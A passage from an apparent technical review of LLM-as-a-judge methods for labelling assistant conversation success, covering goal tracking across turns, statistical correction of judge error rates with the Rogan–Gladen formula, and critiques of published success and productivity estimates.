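| A running summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| A two-stage method of compressing the conversation | 0.392 |
| A model-written list of the requirements that still apply | 0.467 |
| The true final requirements | 0.549 |

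Summaries helped little or not at all, probably because a summary can contain both the old request and the new one without making clear which still applies. The list worked better because the model removed outdated requests from it, along with any conclusions based on them. But even with the true requirements, the score was well below the 0.778 for a task given in one message, so the old material in the conversation must still have interfered.

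An assistant can forget a request once it has met it, but a judge still has to count that request. The judge's list should therefore keep every goal and mark each one as open, met, replaced or withdrawn. In the job conversation, the judge would mark the letter for the senior post as replaced and cite the message about experience as the reason.

Errors can also come from how the model updates the list. The prompt in *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025) gives the model the latest question, the exchange before it and the previous summary of the user's goals. This takes little compute, but if the summary leaves something out, the model can't recover it from earlier turns. When the transcript is finished, there is no hurry, so the judge can reread everything up to the current turn at each update.

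Restating the goal is promising for judges but untested, because none of these experiments measured success labels. A good test would be to run the judge on the paired transcripts with and without the list.

### Judging each request separately

Another remedy is to split the transcript and judge each request separately, so that the opening request can't affect the verdict on later ones. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) does this with conversations in which a simulated user makes three requests. The judge's success labels agreed well with people's (kappa = 0.68), but this doesn't show that the judge would have done worse with the whole conversation. The researchers also knew where each request began, whereas a judge of ordinary transcripts has to work that out.

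Splitting the transcript can also remove evidence. The judge in *ToolTurns* receives only the tool results from the current request. If the assistant correctly reuses information from an earlier lookup, the judge may label that information as fabricated.

The missing evidence could make assistants look worse at follow-up requests than they are. All nine assistants in the study had lower success rates on both follow-ups than on the first request. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the third. Gholami and colleagues say they don't know how much of the decline comes from the missing evidence. A sensible fix is to give the judge all the earlier tool results and the list of goals, and to ask for a verdict on only one request.

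### Requiring evidence for the verdict

A developer can also require the judge to quote the user's message that establishes the current goal and the assistant's reply that meets it. A simple program can then check that both quotes appear in the transcript. This check is useful because GPT-4o quoted phrases that did not appear in Sharfuddin and Breaux's interviews. The quotes also make anchoring easier to spot. If the judge quotes turn 1 as evidence of the goal but the user mentions a different task in turn 5, a person should review the conversation.

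Quotes make a verdict easier to check, but they may not make it more accurate. Brown and colleagues' judges often found the right evidence but didn't use it. *RankJudge* shows that judges differ in how well they locate flaws, but it doesn't test whether requiring them to do so improves their verdicts.

For problems that involve several turns, Zhang, Wang and Lei propose giving the judge a record of what changed, such as the cart before and after each turn. They also propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the release check. They haven't tested either idea. They expect the new categories to help the judge categorize problems correctly but not find many more, because the judge would still need to compare turns.

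Removing misleading information works better than warning the judge about it. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told a judge to disregard the earlier score, or had it reason step by step, its scores shifted just as much. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced the influence of false notes but also made judges ignore correct ones. It is safer to leave earlier scores and reviewers' opinions out of the prompt, and to start a new session for each transcript, as Temkit recommends.

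## From individual labels to a reliable success rate

A success rate calculated directly from a judge's labels includes the judge's mistakes. If the judge labels 5% of conversations failures, the true failure rate could be lower, because some of those conversations succeeded, or higher, because the judge missed other failures. A developer can estimate both kinds of mistake from a sample that people have labeled, and then correct the rate:

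1. Draw a sample in which the judge's rare labels are more common than in the full collection.
2. Have annotators label the sample without seeing the judge's labels.
3. Weight the results to match the full collection.
4. Estimate the judge's error rates, correct the headline rate and give an interval for it.
5. Repeat the check when the judge, the prompt or the mix of users changes.

### Sampling and reweighting

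Suppose a judge labels 500 of 10,000 conversations failures. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 of them, too few to show how often the failure label is right. The developer therefore draws 200 conversations from each label, much as Hicke and Tomlinson drew 100 from each of their three. The annotators' results might look like this:

| Judge's label | Conversations | In the sample | Real failures in the sample | Estimated failures in total |
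|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 500 | 200 | 92 (46%) | 230 |
| Success | 9,500 | 200 | 17 (8.5%) | 808 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 109 | 1,038 |

The estimated failure rate is 10.4%, about twice the judge's 5%. Weighting changes the judge's error rates even more. In the sample, the judge caught 92 of 109 failures, or 84%. In the full collection, it caught about 230 of 1,038, or 22%, because most failures are among the many conversations it labeled successes.

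This estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 14%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 17 failures in the second row, each of which represents almost 48 conversations in the full collection. A simple random sample of 400 would give a slightly narrower interval (3.0 points either way instead of 3.7). An equal draw is therefore best for studying the failure label, but a developer who mainly wants the overall rate should have annotators review mostly conversations that the judge labeled successes.

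The corrected rate also depends on whose labels the developer uses. On WildChat, the corrected completion rate is 70% with labels from one of Hicke and Tomlinson's annotators and 92% with labels from the other. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as success before correcting the rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Reweighting gives the failure rate for the collection the sample came from. The developer can reuse the judge's error rates to correct a later month's failure rate without labeling a new sample. The judge's sensitivity is its recall for failures, and its specificity is its recall for successes.

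Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. The judge's failure labels include real failures that it caught and successes that it got wrong:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms with the true rate gives:

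apparent rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an apparent failure rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 22%, the result depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22.7% |
| 99% | 19.0% |
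| 98% | 15.0% |
| 97% | 10.5% |
| 96% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 0% |

Successes are so common that even at 97% specificity, where the judge mislabels only 3% of them as failures, more than half of its failure labels are wrong. At 95% specificity, false alarms would account for every failure label. A developer who measures only how many failures the judge catches therefore can't correct the success rate.

In the invented sample, specificity is 97%, so the formula gives the same answer as reweighting, apart from rounding. If the judge labels 6% of the next month's conversations failures, the corrected rate rises from 10.5% to 15.8%. With a judge this weak, a one-point change in the apparent rate, even one due to chance, changes the corrected rate by more than five points.

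Zhang, Wang and Lei measured the 22% recall for their coffee-ordering assistant. They calculate that, with recall of 18% to 22% and specificity of 95% to 100%, an apparent defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%. This is only an illustration, because they hadn't measured specificity. They also measured recall over recurring problems, but the formula needs it measured over the same units as the apparent rate, such as conversations.

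### Why a rate of zero can't be corrected

When the apparent rate is zero, as in the batch where the release check missed all 23 defects, the formula's numerator is specificity minus 1, which can't be more than zero. The corrected rate is therefore zero or negative, whatever the sensitivity.

The problem is that the check never reported a failure. It caught none of the defects, so its estimated sensitivity is 0%, and it raised no false alarms, so its specificity is 100%. With these values, the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. A check that never reports a failure gives the same results whether every conversation failed or none did, so the developer can only learn the true rate from people's labels.

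A judge that does no better than guessing has the same problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes the judge labels real failures as failures more often than it labels real successes as failures. If the two rates are equal, the formula's denominator is zero. If they are nearly equal, a small error in any input can greatly change the result.

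### Intervals and repeated checks

A confidence interval for the success rate is too narrow if it accounts only for the sampling of conversations, because the judge's error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines both sources of uncertainty and notes that evaluations typically report a single number, corrected or uncorrected, with no interval.

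A study of AI-written peer reviews, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), shows how to do this by simulation. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of review comments were similar, and the researchers knew the right answer for 164 pairs. On those, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. They then repeated three steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw 82 papers at random from the original 82, allowing repeats, and recalculate the apparent rate.
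2. Draw new values for sensitivity and specificity that reflect the size of the labeled set.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The spread of the results gives the interval. The researchers drew whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. A developer should similarly draw users rather than individual conversations, since one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

The study also applied the error rates from its labeled set to pairs in which people had written both comments, although the labeled set contained no such pairs. The researchers call this "a plausible but untested assumption". A developer makes the same assumption when applying error rates measured in January to conversations from June.

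The assumption can fail even if the judge and the prompt stay the same. Suppose the judge catches 60% of failures in short conversations and 10% in long ones. If failures are evenly split between the two, its overall sensitivity is 35%. If users start having longer conversations, so that four fifths of failures are in long ones, overall sensitivity falls to 20%. The correction would then understate the failure rate until the developer labels a new sample.

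Using one set of judge error rates to compare two assistants is also risky. If the judge labels 5% of each assistant's conversations as failures, the assistants look equally good. But if the judge's sensitivity is 22% for one and 30% for the other, and its specificity is 97% for both, the true failure rates are 10.5% and 7.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting whether the assistants share a labeled sample, how large it is, and the judge's error rates with intervals. It also warns that when two assistants are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

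### Calibrating the judge to each annotator

The Rogan–Gladen correction changes the overall rate but leaves the individual labels as they were. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, adjust the judge's answer for each conversation to match a particular annotator:

1. The judge answers nine separate questions about the conversation, such as whether it is concise, whether the sources are suitable and whether the user would be satisfied. The method records the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer.
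2. A small neural network uses all of these probabilities to predict a given annotator's answers. Some of its weights are the same for everyone, while others are specific to one annotator.
3. The network first learns to predict answers to all nine questions and then concentrates on overall satisfaction.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They tested it on 223 real ones, in which 13 of the original 24 annotators played the user and rated their own conversations from 1 to 4. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old:

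| How the method predicts satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating for every conversation | 0.82 | None |
| Judge's most likely answer | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Judge's average answer | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Judge's satisfaction answer, calibrated to the annotator | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric without annotator-specific weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |

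The judge's own answers were worse than giving every conversation the average rating from the training data. LLM-Rubric's error was roughly half that of this constant guess, and both the extra questions and the annotator-specific weights helped.

It's harder to say how well the method tells good conversations from bad ones. Hashemi and colleagues calculate that halving the error explains about three quarters of the variation in the ratings, but a correlation of 0.35 would normally correspond to about an eighth (0.35² = 0.12). The lower figure is probably safer to rely on. When the network also received the annotator's own answers to the other eight questions, the correlation rose to 0.72, so a judge that answered those questions better could improve the predictions considerably.

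For success labels, the same approach could learn that one annotator calls a conversation such as "Hi" completed and another doesn't, but it wouldn't show which of them is right. It would also need a new test for each product. Hashemi and colleagues tested it only on Azure questions and warn that it may become less accurate as topics or users change, or as developers design assistants to score well on it.

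### Levels, trends and group differences

Published findings that rely on success labels seldom include a correction, but some of them need one more than others:

| Kind of finding | Example | What it requires of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 67% of conversations succeed | Known error rates |
| Trend | The success rate rose over six months | The same error rates throughout |
| Group difference | Experienced users succeed more often | The same error rates for each group |

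For trends and group differences, the Rogan–Gladen equation shows what happens when the requirement holds. Subtracting one group's apparent rate from another's removes the false-alarm term:

apparent difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If a judge is better than guessing and its error rates are the same for both groups, it correctly shows which group has the higher success rate but understates the difference. If its error rates differ between the groups, it can create a difference where there is none or reverse a real one. Either could happen if the judge favors concrete requests and one group writes vaguer requests than the other.

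### Claude's success rate and the productivity estimate

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used Claude to label about a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million transcripts from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All were from one week in November 2025. Claude assessed whether it had completed the task in each transcript successfully, and the full prompt is in an online appendix. By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of the chats and 49% of the API transcripts.

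Appel and colleagues compared the model's labels for Claude.ai with a researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither set fully represents real use. A simple success prompt matched human ratings better than a detailed one, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help enough for them to keep it. They describe their measures as "directionally accurate" and say that none should be taken as exact, but they report no error rates for the success label.

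That makes it hard to infer the true success rate from the 67% figure. The true rate would be 62% if the judge recognizes 90% of real successes and 70% of real failures, but 81% if it recognizes 80% of successes and 90% of failures. The published validation doesn't rule out either case.

The productivity estimate directly uses the level of the success rate. Appel and colleagues first estimated from the time Claude saves that AI could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. They then multiplied the time saved on each task by the task's success rate, which reduced the estimate to 1.2 points for Claude.ai tasks and 1.0 for API tasks. If the true Claude.ai success rate were 62% instead of 67%, the 1.2 figure would be roughly 1.1, and if it were 81%, the figure would be roughly 1.5.

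The adjustment is reasonable in principle because a failed task saves less time, and unreliability lowers the estimate whatever the exact success rate. The estimates depend more on assumptions about work than on the labels. If tasks that AI can't speed up hold back the rest of a job, the adjusted estimates could fall to 0.8 and 0.6 points.

The difference between 67% and 49% is less reliable. Appel and colleagues suggest that chat users may succeed more often because they can clarify and correct. But each API record contains only one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. In the job conversation, a judge given only turn 3 would probably record a failure because the roles were in the wrong city, but one given all six turns would record a success. The judge's errors therefore probably differ between the two services, and nobody has measured by how much.

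### Success on harder tasks

Appel and colleagues also found that success falls as tasks become more complex. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 70% for tasks whose prompts require less than a high school education to understand and 66% for those that require a college degree. On the API, the rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

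If the judge favors concrete requests, this finding might still hold or even be an underestimate, because people may well describe complex work in more detail. Other errors could bias the result in either direction. The judge may miss mistakes in a long technical answer, or it may label a large task unfinished when the user wanted help with only part of it.

The 15-point drop on the API is harder to explain as a labeling error than the four-point difference between education levels, because the judge's error would have to be larger. If the true success rate were 70% for both education levels, the judge would produce the four-point difference by recognizing about 6% fewer of the real successes in the harder group. If the true rate on the API were constant at 60%, the judge would have to recognize 25% fewer to produce the 15-point drop.

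The labels also give an estimate of the task length at which Claude succeeds half the time, which is 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. METR, which tests AI models, puts the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at two hours on a fixed set of software tasks. The 19-hour estimate comes from extending a straight line beyond most of the data, and it relies on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would take a person. Appel and colleagues stress that users choose what to bring to Claude and may avoid tasks they expect to fail. They add that a better model might not raise the success rate, because users might give it harder work.

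### Whether experienced users succeed more often

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the Economic Index report of March 2026, compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about three points within the same narrow type of task, and about four when the researchers also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

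These controls make it less likely that easier tasks explain experienced users' results, but they don't account for how people phrase their requests. Two users might both want a company valuation, but one attaches the accounts and specifies a method while the other writes "is this company worth buying?" A judge that gives concrete requests higher scores would favor the first user even if the assistant helped both equally.

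Concrete requests may also produce better answers, which is part of what Anthropic means by learning to use AI. The labels can't separate this benefit from the judge's bias, and a difference of three to five points is small enough that either could explain it. To find out, researchers would have to measure the judge's error rates separately for new and experienced users. If the judge recognizes about 85% of real successes, reliably detecting a six-point difference in that rate between the groups would take roughly 600 human-labeled successful conversations from each.

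Anthropic gives two other explanations that don't involve the judge. Early adopters may be more technical, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, so they wouldn't appear among the experienced users. Following the same people over time would help with both.

### Completion labels and thumbs ratings

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, checked success labels differently, using Bing Copilot conversations from 2024. They sorted the conversations into 332 work activities from a US government database of occupations. For each activity, they compared the share of conversations that GPT-4o-mini labeled completed with the share of thumbs ratings that were positive. Across activities, the correlation between the two shares was above 0.75.

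Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the judge's agreement with people on WildChat is low. This is compatible with the correlation, which compares averages. If the judge makes random mistakes, they largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, so it can rank activities well while often being wrong about a single conversation. The thumbs ratings also came from a separate set of conversations, so the comparison doesn't test individual labels.

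Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect a whole activity. If people ask for edits more concretely than they ask for data analysis, and also enjoy the results more, edits would get higher completion and thumbs ratings even if the judge were measuring concreteness instead of completion. Tomlinson and colleagues call the completion label "an imperfect proxy for true task completion". They also note that people who do certain tasks may be more critical or more likely to leave a rating, which would bias thumbs ratings.

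The paper's main conclusion doesn't depend much on these completion labels. It ranks occupations by how well AI applies to them, combining how often people use AI for an occupation's activities, how often AI completes them and how much of each activity it can handle. A ranking based on use alone correlated at 0.88 with the final ranking, and adding how much of each activity AI can handle raised the correlation to 0.95. Completion accounts for only the remaining 0.05, so the finding that AI is most applicable to work with information would hold even if the judge were fairly inaccurate.

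Individual occupations can still move far in the ranking. Graphic designers and some other artistic occupations were in the top 3% by use alone but fell to the middle, mainly because Copilot seldom completed visual design work. Users also gave design low thumbs ratings, which makes this result more convincing than the judge's labels alone would.

### More active users and changes over time

Hicke and Tomlinson used the same kind of label to compare people who used Bing Copilot on at least 26 days with those who used it on 10 or fewer. The most active users had higher completion rates for most kinds of request, but the differences varied widely:

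| Type of request | Difference for the most active users |
|---|---|
| Summarizing | +19.3 points |
| Translating or converting | +15.1 points |
| Open-ended discovery | +12.8 points |
| Analysis | +7.9 points |
| Generating text | +4.6 points |
| Looking up information | +3.6 points |
| Creating images | +0.3 points |
| Finding a website | −4.8 points |

A difference of 19 points is too large to dismiss as noise, but suspiciously large for this judge. When we weight the annotators' results to match all of WildChat, the judge correctly labeled about 91% of completed conversations and 37% of the others by one annotator's labels, and 85% and 48% by the other's. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 is therefore about 0.3 for both annotators. If these error rates applied equally to both groups on Bing Copilot, the judge would shrink any true difference to about 30% of its size, so an apparent difference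 of 19 points would mean a true difference of 60 to 70 points, which is hard to believe.

Either the judge is much more accurate on Bing Copilot than on WildChat, or its errors differ between active and occasional users. Hicke and Tomlinson suspect that active users frame complex tasks more concretely, which fits the second explanation. An occasional user might type "summarize this" and forget to paste the text. The data support the claim that active users have more conversations with a clear task and a clear result, but not that the assistant serves them better than occasional users who ask for the same thing.

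Completion also rose over the six months of the study. The judge was the same throughout, which rules out a change of judge, a common cause of false trends, but the users changed. The average message became about 1.5 times as complex, mostly because new users had different habits from earlier ones. If the new users also wrote more concrete requests, the completion rate could rise even if the assistant didn't improve.

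Following individual users avoids much of this problem because it compares each person with themselves. Hicke and Tomlinson found that a person's completion rate rose by at most about 2% over their time with Bing Copilot, and concluded that people's habits hardly change. That conclusion is less certain for completion, because a judge with the error rates measured on WildChat makes real changes look about a third of their size. A measured rise of 2% could be a true rise of around 7%.
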